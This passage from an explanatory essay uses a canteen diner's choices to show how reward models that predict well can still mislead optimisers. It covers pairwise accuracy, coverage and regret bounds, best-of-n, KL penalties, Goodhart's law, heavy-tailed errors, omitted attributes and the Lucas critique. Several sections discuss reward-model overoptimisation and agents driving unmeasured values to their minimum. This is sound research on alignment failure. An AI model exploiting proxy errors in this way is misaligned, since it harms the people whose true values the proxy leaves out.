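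Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a better assumption about error might solve the problem. They propose treating people as "resource-rational", meaning that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. They suggest that a system using this assumption could give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought, and could infer what someone was trying to do from a plan that failed. They write that the approach "may avoid" Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and that caution seems right. The assumption makes the mirror-image person very implausible, since using limited resources well to get the opposite of what you want is not rational. But it doesn't by itself show how much of Ana's 0.85 is habit. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that anyone can do such an analysis in practice. They add that explaining biases as efficient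 adaptations assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they say is certainly false. That objection applies less to a model that starts from the person's own goals and adds only the time and effort that thinking takes.

Economists face a similar problem with decisions that play out over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to identify their rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they discount the future. An analyst who already knows some of these can infer others. For example, if the analyst knows that a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, the player's choices can reveal their beliefs. In Ana's case, however, the reward is what the kitchen wants to find out.

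Data on how long people take to choose can also help, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show in *Time Will Tell*. Choosing x more than half the time does not show that someone prefers x unless we assume something about the noise in their choices. Suppose Ana's liking for each dish fluctuates randomly around a fixed average. She could prefer fruit on average and still take dessert on 70% of evenings, if she usually leans slightly towards dessert but occasionally has a strong craving for fruit. People tend to decide faster when they feel more strongly, so in that case she would choose fruit quickly. If she is slow whenever she chooses fruit, the analyst can rule this explanation out and conclude that she prefers dessert.

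However, this method would probably not detect a habit. Ana's habit pulls her towards dessert every evening and makes her quick to take it, and the method would count those quick choices as evidence of preference.

The kitchen could also experiment by moving the desserts away from the till. If that removes the habit completely, Ana's share of desserts should fall from 70% to 38% under the habit explanation and stay the same under the taste explanation. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar tie in how people learn from feedback, where a passive observer cannot distinguish a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in a rescaled one. But a result of 38% would decide between the explanations only if the analyst assumes that moving the desserts changes Ana's habit and not her taste. Someone could reply that Ana values a dessert more when it is close. Most people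 would find that reply strained, but they would be relying on a shared normative assumption.

With some structured models, an analyst can recover a person's preferences without an experiment. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) presents one that uses choices from menus of two and three options. The analyst infers preferences from how a third option changes the relative popularity of the other two. The paper also warns that ranking options by how often people choose them can mislead about welfare. The recovered preferences are only as reliable as the model's assumptions about the two systems of thinking.

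Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the decision process. A poker player who calls a bet may want money and think her cards are probably better than her opponent's, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his are better. If we could see that she works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it exceeds one half, we would conclude that she wants money. With a human brain, we would first have to establish which activity represents that chance, and that also takes assumptions.

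People routinely judge whether choices reflect taste or habit, even when both explanations predict those choices equally well. To do so, they need an extra assumption or a different kind of evidence, which the analyst has to defend on grounds other than how well the model forecasts choices.

### Almost every pair right

Real models also make errors, and a few errors can matter a lot to an optimiser. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions with 99% accuracy. A system acting on that model would supply more boring tasks, even if a shortcut to the goal became available. A model that includes the goal could be right on all 100 days, but small mistakes about how the plan works could bring its accuracy below 99%. Selecting for accuracy would then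 favour the model that is wrong about what the person wants.

A model might rank 1,000 options correctly from best to worst, except that it puts the worst one first. Of the 499,500 pairs of options, it gets only the 999 that include the worst option wrong. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 99.8%, but an optimiser that picks its top-ranked option will always pick the worst one.

Suppose a model ranks n options correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 2/n of the pairs wrong. With a million options, it would rank 99.9998% of pairs correctly, but an optimiser using it would still pick the worst option.

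Errors at the top can also come from the form of the model. Xing gives a case with three options, expressed here as percentages. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, but only narrowly, because in Xing's example its advantages are hard to notice. No set of utilities fits all three percentages under the logistic rule, so a Bradley–Terry model can only approximate them. With equal amounts of data on each pair, the best fit ranks B first, because B beats C so heavily, and predicts that people will choose A over B only 47% of the time. More data of the same kind would not change this.

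Actual votes contain some of this inconsistency. Xing analyses human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from AI systems, and finds cyclic patterns too large to be sampling noise. A single score per answer cannot represent these cycles. This does not show that the site ranks the wrong system first.

### Coverage and the size of the possible loss

The example with 1,000 options shows that a model can predict accurately and still lead to a bad result. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 conference paper, calls this an error-regret mismatch and proves two general results about it. If a reward model's expected error on test data is low enough, even the worst-case regret is low. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow large regret. These results are consistent because how low the error must be depends on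 the data distribution.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a tester draws options from the base policy and measures ε², the average squared difference between an option's score and its true value. For a policy π, define the coverage coefficient

C(π) = average over π's outputs of (probability under π / probability under the base policy).

A high C(π) means that the base policy rarely produces what π often produces, so the tester has seldom checked those options. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the average error on π's own outputs is at most √C(π) × ε. An optimiser can go wrong by underrating the best policy or by overrating the one it picks. Since the policy it picks has at least as high an average score as the best one,

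regret ≤ ε × (√C(best policy) + √C(chosen policy)).

If the base policy produces every option with probability at least q, no coefficient exceeds 1/q, and regret is at most 2ε/√q. A low enough error ε therefore guarantees low regret. With 1,000 equally likely options, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires ε below about 0.0016. If a single score accounts for all of the error, that score can be off by at most 0.05.

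We can also construct a failure for any fixed ε between 0 and 1, however small. Suppose the base policy produces one terrible option with probability ε². The model scores that option too high by 1, which is enough to rank it first, and scores everything else correctly. The average squared error under the base policy is exactly ε², but the optimiser always picks the terrible option.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that no way of using the scores can avoid this problem entirely. They assume that true values and scores lie within a fixed range, and that the only guarantee about the scores is their average squared error over the base policy, ε². When C is at least 16, every selection method has some case where it falls short of a policy with coverage coefficient at most C by at least ¼ × √(C × ε²).

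Suppose the true values of our 1,000 options are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model scores them all correctly except the worst, which it scores just above 1. The average squared error, ε², is then about 0.001. A policy that always picks the best option has C = 1,000, so √(C × ε²) is about 1, which is the whole range of values. A policy that picks from the top tenth with equal probability has an average value of 0.95 and C = 10, so √(C × ε²) is only about 0.1. We can therefore realistically compete with the top-tenth policy, though in the worst case we have no hope of competing with the best single option.

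Best-of-n takes advantage of this only if n is neither too small nor too large. For the same 1,000 equally likely options, we can calculate how the result changes with n.

| n | Chance of drawing the terrible option | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Huang and colleagues' bound on the regret of best-of-n also has two opposing terms. One falls roughly as C/n, because more draws make a good option more likely to appear. The other grows as √n × ε, because a badly overrated option also becomes more likely to appear. Even with the best choice of n, regret in hard cases shrinks only as ε^(2/3). If ε falls from 0.1 to 0.001, regret falls by a factor of about 22, while the best possible method would reduce it by a factor of 100. Best-of-n does about as well as any method under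 the stricter condition that the policy it is compared with makes no output much more probable than the base policy does.

These results take the errors in the scores as given. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, examine the choices used to fit the model. They assume, in the instrumentalist's favour, that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and that their true rewards are a weighted sum of known features of each option. They still construct a four-option case in which the option with the highest fitted reward has a true reward at least 0.1 below the best option's on average, however many comparisons are used. This can happen because an option that people have hardly ever compared with the others may get a fitted reward that is far too high.

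Zhu and colleagues propose scoring each option by a cautious estimate, at the low end of its likely range, instead of by the best estimate. Suppose the model gives a familiar curry a utility of 1, give or take 0.1, and an unfamiliar stew a utility of 2, give or take 1.5. A cautious optimiser compares 0.9 with 0.5 and chooses the curry, so Ana misses out if the stew is in fact better. In the four-option case, the loss under this method shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. In general, the data need to cover the best policy well but need not cover every bad option, because the method marks down options with little data.

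*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that comparisons identify differences in reward only among the options they cover. This limit applies however well the model forecasts choices on average.

### What a penalty for straying changes

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that low prediction error can still lead to high regret when developers penalise a policy for moving away from the base policy. Under the KL penalty used in the RLHF loop, the optimal policy weights each response by its base probability times exp(score/λ), so a high enough score can outweigh a very small base probability.

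Suppose nearly all of the generator's recipes have a true value of 1 and a score of 1, but one in a million has a true value of 0 and a score of 2. The score's average squared error is 0.000004. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the optimised generator writes the bad recipe about 2% of the time. Halving the penalty to λ = 0.05 raises that to more than 99%.

A KL penalty gives some protection if scores are bounded, because the penalty then limits how many times likelier any output can become. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses bounded scores to prove that RLHF can work without data on every possible output, and it notes that developers commonly clip or rescale rewards. But the limit on how much likelier an output can become grows exponentially with the range of scores divided by λ, so the guarantee requires an extremely small error when λ is small.

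Huang and colleagues recommend a chi-squared penalty, which penalises making rare outputs common much more heavily than a KL penalty does. Each output's probability then rises in proportion to its score above a threshold, instead of exponentially. With a weight of 0.05 on this penalty, the bad recipe in the example becomes about 21 times likelier but still appears only 21 times in a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weight, this method achieves the best possible worst-case regret up to a constant factor, and that a KL penalty can fail to do so whatever its strength. Choosing a suitable weight requires knowing roughly how large the error is and how well the base policy covers good options. The penalty would also hold back an equally rare excellent recipe with the same score, since the optimiser has no information that distinguishes the two.

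### Poor forecasts that lead to good choices

Steinhardt and Evans write that predicting human actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning human values. The 1,000 options can also illustrate the claim that it isn't necessary. If a model ranks the best option first, an optimiser that searches all 1,000 will pick it, however the model orders the other 999. The model ranks about half of all pairs correctly if that order is random, which is hardly better than guessing, and only 0.2% if it is the reverse of the true order.

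The worst-case theorems are compatible with this. They bound how bad the result could be if a model's errors fell in the most damaging places, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that bounds based on squared error may be too pessimistic in practice. For example, adding 100 to every score makes the squared error very large but does not change which option wins. Errors affect optimisation when they change which options rank near the top, so experiments are needed to establish how accuracy relates to results for actual reward models.

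A model that is right only about the best option is an unreliable target, though, because the optimiser may never consider that option. The reversed model works for an optimiser that searches all 1,000 options, but best-of-10 has only about a 1% chance of drawing the best one, and otherwise it picks the worst of the ten. The model that wrongly ranked the worst option first does well with best-of-10 but fails when the optimiser searches everything.

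## How optimisation selects a model's errors and sacrifices what it omits

A fitted model's errors have causes, such as noise in the data or an unrecorded feature, and these causes influence which options the model overrates. Worst-case theorems instead assume that the errors fall wherever they do the most damage. Depending on the kind of error, an optimiser that relies on the model can achieve most of the possible gain or end up with a loss.

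In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to exam scores, citation counts and reward models alike. A Goodhart effect is any way in which selecting for a measure weakens its link with what it measured. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four:

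- Regressional: choosing options for their high scores also chooses them for the noise that helped to raise those scores.
- Extremal: the search for a high score leads to options unlike those on which anyone has checked the score.
- Causal: somebody acts to raise the score in a way that bypasses true value, and the action breaks the link between them.
- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own exploit the fact that somebody is selecting on the score.

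Regressional and extremal effects need nothing more than selection. They would occur even if no diner or labeler ever reacted to the optimiser.

### Errors that fall at random

Suppose each recipe's true value V comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's score is U = V + X, where the error X has the same distribution and is independent of V. The correlation ρ between score and true value is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. The model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, since that share is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π for normal variables.

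The canteen cooks the highest-scoring of 100 recipes. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, and the scores are √2 times as spread out, so the top score averages about 3.5. On average, half of that is the recipe's true value V and half is the error X, so the chosen recipe has a true value of about 1.8. A perfect model would have chosen a recipe with a true value of about 2.5 on average.

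| n | Top score | True value of the winner | Best true value on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The score is twice the winner's true value at every n, so it is a very poor forecast. But the winner's true value keeps rising as n grows, and the optimiser always gets a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect model would bring. If the errors are normally distributed, we can calculate ρ from accuracy alone. A model that ranks 60% of pairs correctly by true value gets 31% of the possible gain, and one that ranks 90% correctly gets 95%. If all errors were like this, an instrumentalist could go from using a model for prediction to using it for optimisation with little further argument.

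The correlation between score and true value falls from 0.71 across all recipes to about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign because true value keeps rising even as the correlation fades towards zero. They prove that the pattern persists when normally distributed errors are correlated with true value, provided true value varies more than the errors do. Without such a condition, the errors could be large enough, and negatively correlated enough with true value, to make the model rank options backwards, but a held-out test would reveal this because accuracy would be below 50%.

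Decision analysts call the gap between the top-scoring option's score and its true value the optimiser's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. Whoever picks that project will usually be disappointed, much as the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the prize.

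The standard Bayesian remedy is to combine each score with what the analyst knows about options in general, which pulls the score towards the average. In the canteen example, this halves every score, which removes the overstatement but leaves the same recipe on top. The correction changes the winner only when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a familiar recipe that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an estimated value of 1.6, while a new recipe that scores 3 with an error variance of 4 has an estimated value of only 0.6.

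*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat for this reason. But the correction depends on knowing how the errors are distributed, including the very large ones that a held-out sample rarely contains.

### When very large errors are less rare

Normally distributed errors do limited damage because very large ones hardly ever occur. A recipe could score 6 because its value is 3 and the error is 3, or because its value is 0, which is average, and the error is 6. If value and error both follow a standard normal distribution, the even split is about 8,000 times more likely. But if value stays normal and the probability density of large errors falls off only as 1/x⁴, an average recipe with an error of 6 is nearly six times more likely than the even split. For a score of 10, an average recipe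 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times more likely than a split of 5 and 5.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens when errors have such a tail and the true value doesn't. To illustrate one of their cases, suppose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a model's error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³ for every x above 0.1. The model is an excellent predictor, with scores that have a correlation of 0.96 with true value and rank about 95% of pairs correctly.

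The kitchen keeps only the recipes that score at least m. When m is at least 1.1, their average true value is m/(2m − 1), which falls as m rises.

| Minimum score | Share of recipes kept | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1.07 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

Moderate selection works almost as well as it could, but extreme selection leaves the kitchen with recipes no better on average than a random one. Among recipes that score at least 2, a higher score suggests a worse recipe. Those worth 1 score 2.5 on average, and those worth 0 score 3. A worthless recipe needs a larger error to reach 2, and with this kind of tail, errors that exceed a higher threshold typically exceed it by a wider margin.

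El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the correlation between measure and goal to derive a rough rule for where to stop selecting. They suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, it may be counterproductive to be more selective than taking the top 49%, and that safely selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. I would not rely on the exact figures, because in the example above their rule means stopping at about the top 30%, but value keeps improving until the top 8%. They are still right that unlimited selection isn't safe, even with a correlation higher than most forecasters achieve.

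Exponential errors are the boundary case between the two patterns. If true values are again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the error is exponential with an average of 0.1, the average true value of the selected recipes rises to about 0.9 as the bar is raised, then stays there however high the bar goes.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general results, assuming that error and true value are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than true value's, the average true value of options scoring above t returns to the overall average as t grows. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of these options grows without limit. The paper also shows that a KL penalty does not prevent the return to the overall average.

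They call that outcome catastrophic, which overstates it. As long as errors are independent of true value, selecting on the score cannot do worse on average than not selecting at all, because a better option always needs a smaller error in its favour to reach a given score. In the outcome they describe, a developer who hoped that training would make a system safer gains nothing. Optimisation can leave people worse off than before only if the errors depend on the options' true value.

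### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling, with 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. They scored tens of thousands of sequences of random tokens (word fragments) and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama texts were approximately normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

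Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for texts that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama had about an e^−1340 chance of writing it. If the scores had a heavy tail, a gain this small would not be so improbable.

This is decent evidence about two small models, but Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny fraction of the possible token sequences, so a better method might find far higher scores. They also measured the tail of the score, while the theorems concern the tail of the error. A light-tailed score could be the sum of a heavy-tailed value and a heavy-tailed error that cancel out, though they consider this unlikely. Tails may also vary between prompts, and *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models them that way.

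*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance how heavy the error's tail is, because nobody can write down the true goal, and concludes that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Not knowing the tail is not by itself evidence that it is heavy, but the paper also argues that the error can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out. This second argument does not need heavy-tailed noise, and it would make errors depend on the option.

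### Errors that depend on true value

Independence is the more doubtful of the two assumptions behind the reassuring results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which optimising against small reward models eventually lowered the true value, which light-tailed, independent errors cannot do. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are dependent, since the tails they measured in open reward models look light. They acknowledge that their search may have missed heavier tails, or that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

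Dependence between a model's errors and the true value V can do damage even when it seems to make the model better. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a model that scores every option perfectly except ordinary ones, those with V between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. If errors that large applied to all options, optimising would raise true value without limit. When they apply only to ordinary options, it doesn't, because a very high score is much more likely to come from an ordinary option with a large positive error than from an exceptional option. Kwa and colleagues say that the winner's value tends to 0. By my calculation it tends to 1, because the best ordinary options need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but either way optimising eventually stops raising true value.

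Optimising can also do worse than chance. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions whose right and wrong answers have normally distributed scores with different spreads. Suppose half of a system's answers are right. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The wrong answers' scores could vary more if some are obvious nonsense and others are polished and persuasive. With these scores, a right answer outscores a wrong one 71% of the time.

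Among answers that score above 1, 66% are right. One answer in 44 scores above 3, and 50% of those are right, the same as with no selection. About one in 4,300 scores above 5, and 7% of those are right. Neither the right nor the wrong answers have heavy-tailed scores. Most of the highest-scoring answers are wrong simply because wrong answers' scores vary more.

The paper estimates the number of drafts at which wrong answers catch up as

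n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

This gives about 7 for the example, which is too low as an exact turning point but shows how sensitive that point is to the average score of right answers. If that average were 2 instead of 1, n* would be about 3,000. A developer might therefore be safe in practice even though wrong answers would eventually outscore right ones. *Whether or Where?* (2026) distinguishes whether the tails favour wrong answers from whether they do so within the number of drafts that anyone will generate.

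Losses can be larger when errors are heavy-tailed and their distribution depends on an option's true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but worse options have heavier-tailed errors. As selection becomes stronger, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. Comparing the mean and variance of the model's errors on good and bad options would show no difference.

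Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which lighter-tailed errors speed up the damage. The largest errors belong to the options worth least, and true value falls to its minimum. When the density of large errors falls as 1/x³, raising an already high selection bar tenfold divides the selected options' average value by about 100. When it falls as 1/x⁴, a lighter tail, the same change divides it by about 1,000. An analyst therefore has to know which options the large errors belong to as well as how heavy the tail is.

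### Outside the range of the data

Extremal effects are a common source of dependence, because a model's errors tend to grow as options move away from the data. Suppose Ana's liking for a dish with s grams of salt is 2s − 0.25s², and every recorded dish contains between 0 and 2 grams. For these dishes, the straight line 1.5s is never off by more than 0.25 and ranks every pair correctly.

Ana would most like a dish with 4 grams of salt, but a generator that maximises the model's straight-line score keeps adding more. At 6 grams she likes the result no more than the saltiest dish on record, and at 8 grams no more than a dish with no salt. At 10 grams the model's score is 15, but the true value is −5. The model's held-out accuracy on dishes like those on record is already 100%, so greater accuracy on such dishes could not have prevented the failure.

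Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The analyst's formula was too simple, but the missing term hardly mattered in the range of the data. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where the relationship itself is different beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, and more data from calm days would not reveal the problem. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and adds that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

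### What the model leaves out

Ana can't taste fibre, so it never affects what she chooses. Even a perfect model of her choices therefore gives fibre no weight, however much it matters to her health.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when an optimiser works on a proxy with such a gap. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Every attribute uses limited resources, so a cost function that rises with each attribute determines which states are feasible. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The person gives an AI system a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible.

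They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose the generator's final recipe still contained more fibre than the minimum. Removing a little would free money or room on the plate, which the generator could use to add flavour. That would raise the score, so the recipe could not have been final.

The generator will cut fibre even if its objective doesn't penalise fibre, as long as fibre uses up resources. But it is a strong assumption that every attribute does. If beans are the cheapest way to make a stew taste good, the fibre comes with them, and taking it out would raise the cost. The theorem doesn't cover attributes that are bundled in this way, and many things that people care about probably are, at least over some range.

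Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement and no quantity can fall below zero, maximising the proxy yields about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true value rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

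*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a similar result by Wang and Huang, who prove that an AI agent optimising a limited set of evaluation measures must under-invest in the dimensions of quality those measures omit.

### When an omission does harm

An unmentioned attribute may fall to its minimum without disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable or the attribute might matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, now known as Compactness. For any level of true value u, the states that are within the resource limit and worth at least u, ignoring the lower bounds on attributes, must form a closed and bounded set. Moving far enough in any direction then either exceeds the resource limit or reduces true value below u. Diminishing returns often have this effect.

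They prove that Compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, optimisation can make true value arbitrarily low when an attribute the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this condition doesn't capture when proxies fail. His example has two goods, say happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither good can fall below 0, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so somebody maximises x alone.

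If the world starts at (3, 3) and the optimiser uses up spare resources before it cuts into y, the world follows this path:

| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At the end, 2^0 takes up 1 of the 20 units, so x is the base-2 logarithm of 19, or about 4.25. True value has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If the world instead starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, the optimiser ends at the same point, but true value rises to 4.25.

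Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only one of them ends in a loss. The theorem shows only that the loss would be severe if the lower bound were low enough. If y could fall to −10, for example, the optimiser would push it there to gain another 0.07 of x, and true value would end at about −5.7. With a bound of 0, someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off.

Neth also objects that Compactness excludes too much. When attributes have no lower bounds, it fails whenever utility has one. If every state is worth at least some level u, then the set of feasible states worth at least u contains every feasible state, and that set is unbounded. But proxies can fail in such cases too. Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1. The states keep their order, the optimiser goes to the same corner, and someone who starts at (3,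 3) still ends up worse off. Unbounded utilities also cause problems in decisions under uncertainty, which is a separate reason to avoid them.

He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires every feasible state with the highest true value to have at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum. Optimising the proxy drives every unmentioned attribute to its minimum, so it can't end at the best state. In the example, the best state has 3.32 of y, so Minimal Balance holds. The regret is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, from either starting point.

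Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some unmentioned attribute is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave people worse off than they were. The condition holds at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

Actual Balance improves on Compactness because it focuses on what people stand to lose from the present state. It also suits an instrumentalist, who may doubt that true value has a meaningful numerical scale. It depends only on which states are better than which, so any rescaling that keeps their order leaves it unchanged. But it assumes much of what it explains. Once we grant that life with no y is worse than life now, and that the optimiser removes all the y, the harm follows immediately. The difficulty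 is in judging whether some omitted attribute is that important. In another of Neth's examples, an academic department maximises its number of publications. The omitted attribute there is the papers' significance, and it probably is that important, because no number of insignificant papers would make up for its loss.

If a model's errors are independent of true value, optimisation cannot push average true value below its starting level. If the errors are also light-tailed, optimisation can keep raising average true value. When errors depend on true value, optimisation can do harm, even if the model ranked every held-out pair correctly. Harm is certain if Actual Balance holds, every attribute uses resources, and the optimiser settles on the state that maximises the proxy.

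Few optimisers get that far, and Neth stresses that the theorem describes only the long run, not how fast the damage comes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a different model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that proxy, while a less capable agent can improve on the present. On the path from (3, 3), true value stays above its starting level until x reaches 4, and x stops at 4.25, so the whole net loss comes in the last fifth of the proxy's improvement.

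## When acting on a model changes the choices it predicts

An optimiser that adds salt or cuts fibre changes Ana's dinner, but not how much she likes a dish with a given amount of salt. Other relations in a choice model are less stable. People choose partly by what they expect, and they base their expectations on how the canteen has behaved. When the canteen changes its behaviour to act on the model, those expectations can change too, and the fitted relation may no longer hold.

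### An equation that worked until the Bank relied on it

Goodhart's law came from a case of this kind. In the memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart recalls joining the Bank of England in 1968 and estimating how much money people and firms hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable for both a narrow measure of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this result to argue against direct limits on bank lending, because if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could control the money supply through those rates alone.

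A new policy along these lines began in 1971. Although the equation for M1 kept working, broad money grew far faster over the next two years than its equation predicted. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart thinks much of the growth came from how the new policy changed the banks' behaviour. They competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money.

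Similar equations broke down in most developed countries in those years, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the central bank's preferred indicator. Goodhart based his law on this observation and stated it in a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. In a text reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation.

### The Lucas critique

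Goodhart's remark doesn't explain why a regularity should collapse, but the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists fit equations to what households spend and what firms invest. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and what they expect depends on government policy, so a change of policy can change the equations.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy machines. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by treating each change as permanent. But a company that expects the credit to disappear next year has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas considers a credit that stays off for five years on average and then lasts for one. Using plausible figures for interest and depreciation, he finds that switching it on stimulates investment about 4.5 times as much as their method implies.

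As another example, suppose firms produce 0.5% above trend for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what they expected, because they mistake part of a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own goods. Inflation has fluctuated around 2% for years, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who fits a line to output and inflation over those years will find that 4% inflation goes with output 1% above trend. If the government then holds inflation at 4%, output will return to trend once firms expect 4%, though the line still predicts a gain of 1%.

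Lucas praised the short-term forecasting record of the economists' models and expected it to improve. He noted that forecasters refitted their equations often and, if recent forecasts had been too high, lowered the next ones by the average error. This works well when a relationship drifts slowly, whatever the cause, but it doesn't show how the relationship would respond to an untried policy. Lucas concluded that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can compare policies. This contradicts the instrumentalist's inference that a model that forecasts well can serve as an optimisation target.

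His alternative was a structural model, which derives choices from parameters that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's tastes, and from an account of how people's expectations respond to policy. A correlational model only describes which choices go with which conditions under the current policy. But a model is structural only with respect to particular changes. Parameters that stay the same after a new tax credit might change during a war.

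### The "popular" mark

Suppose that on Fridays Ana's canteen cooks a single dish, and diners either buy it or go to the sandwich bar across the road. Half the dishes are good and half are poor, but nobody can tell which by looking. The kitchen marks a dish "popular" if most people finished it last time. It marks 80% of the good dishes and 20% of the poor ones, so a marked dish is good four times in five.

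Diners value a dish by the chance q that it is good, and they buy it with probability

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3q − 1.5))).

The till therefore records that 71% of diners buy the dish when it has the mark and 29% when it doesn't. A choice model fitted to these records predicts both shares correctly, including on held-out Fridays.

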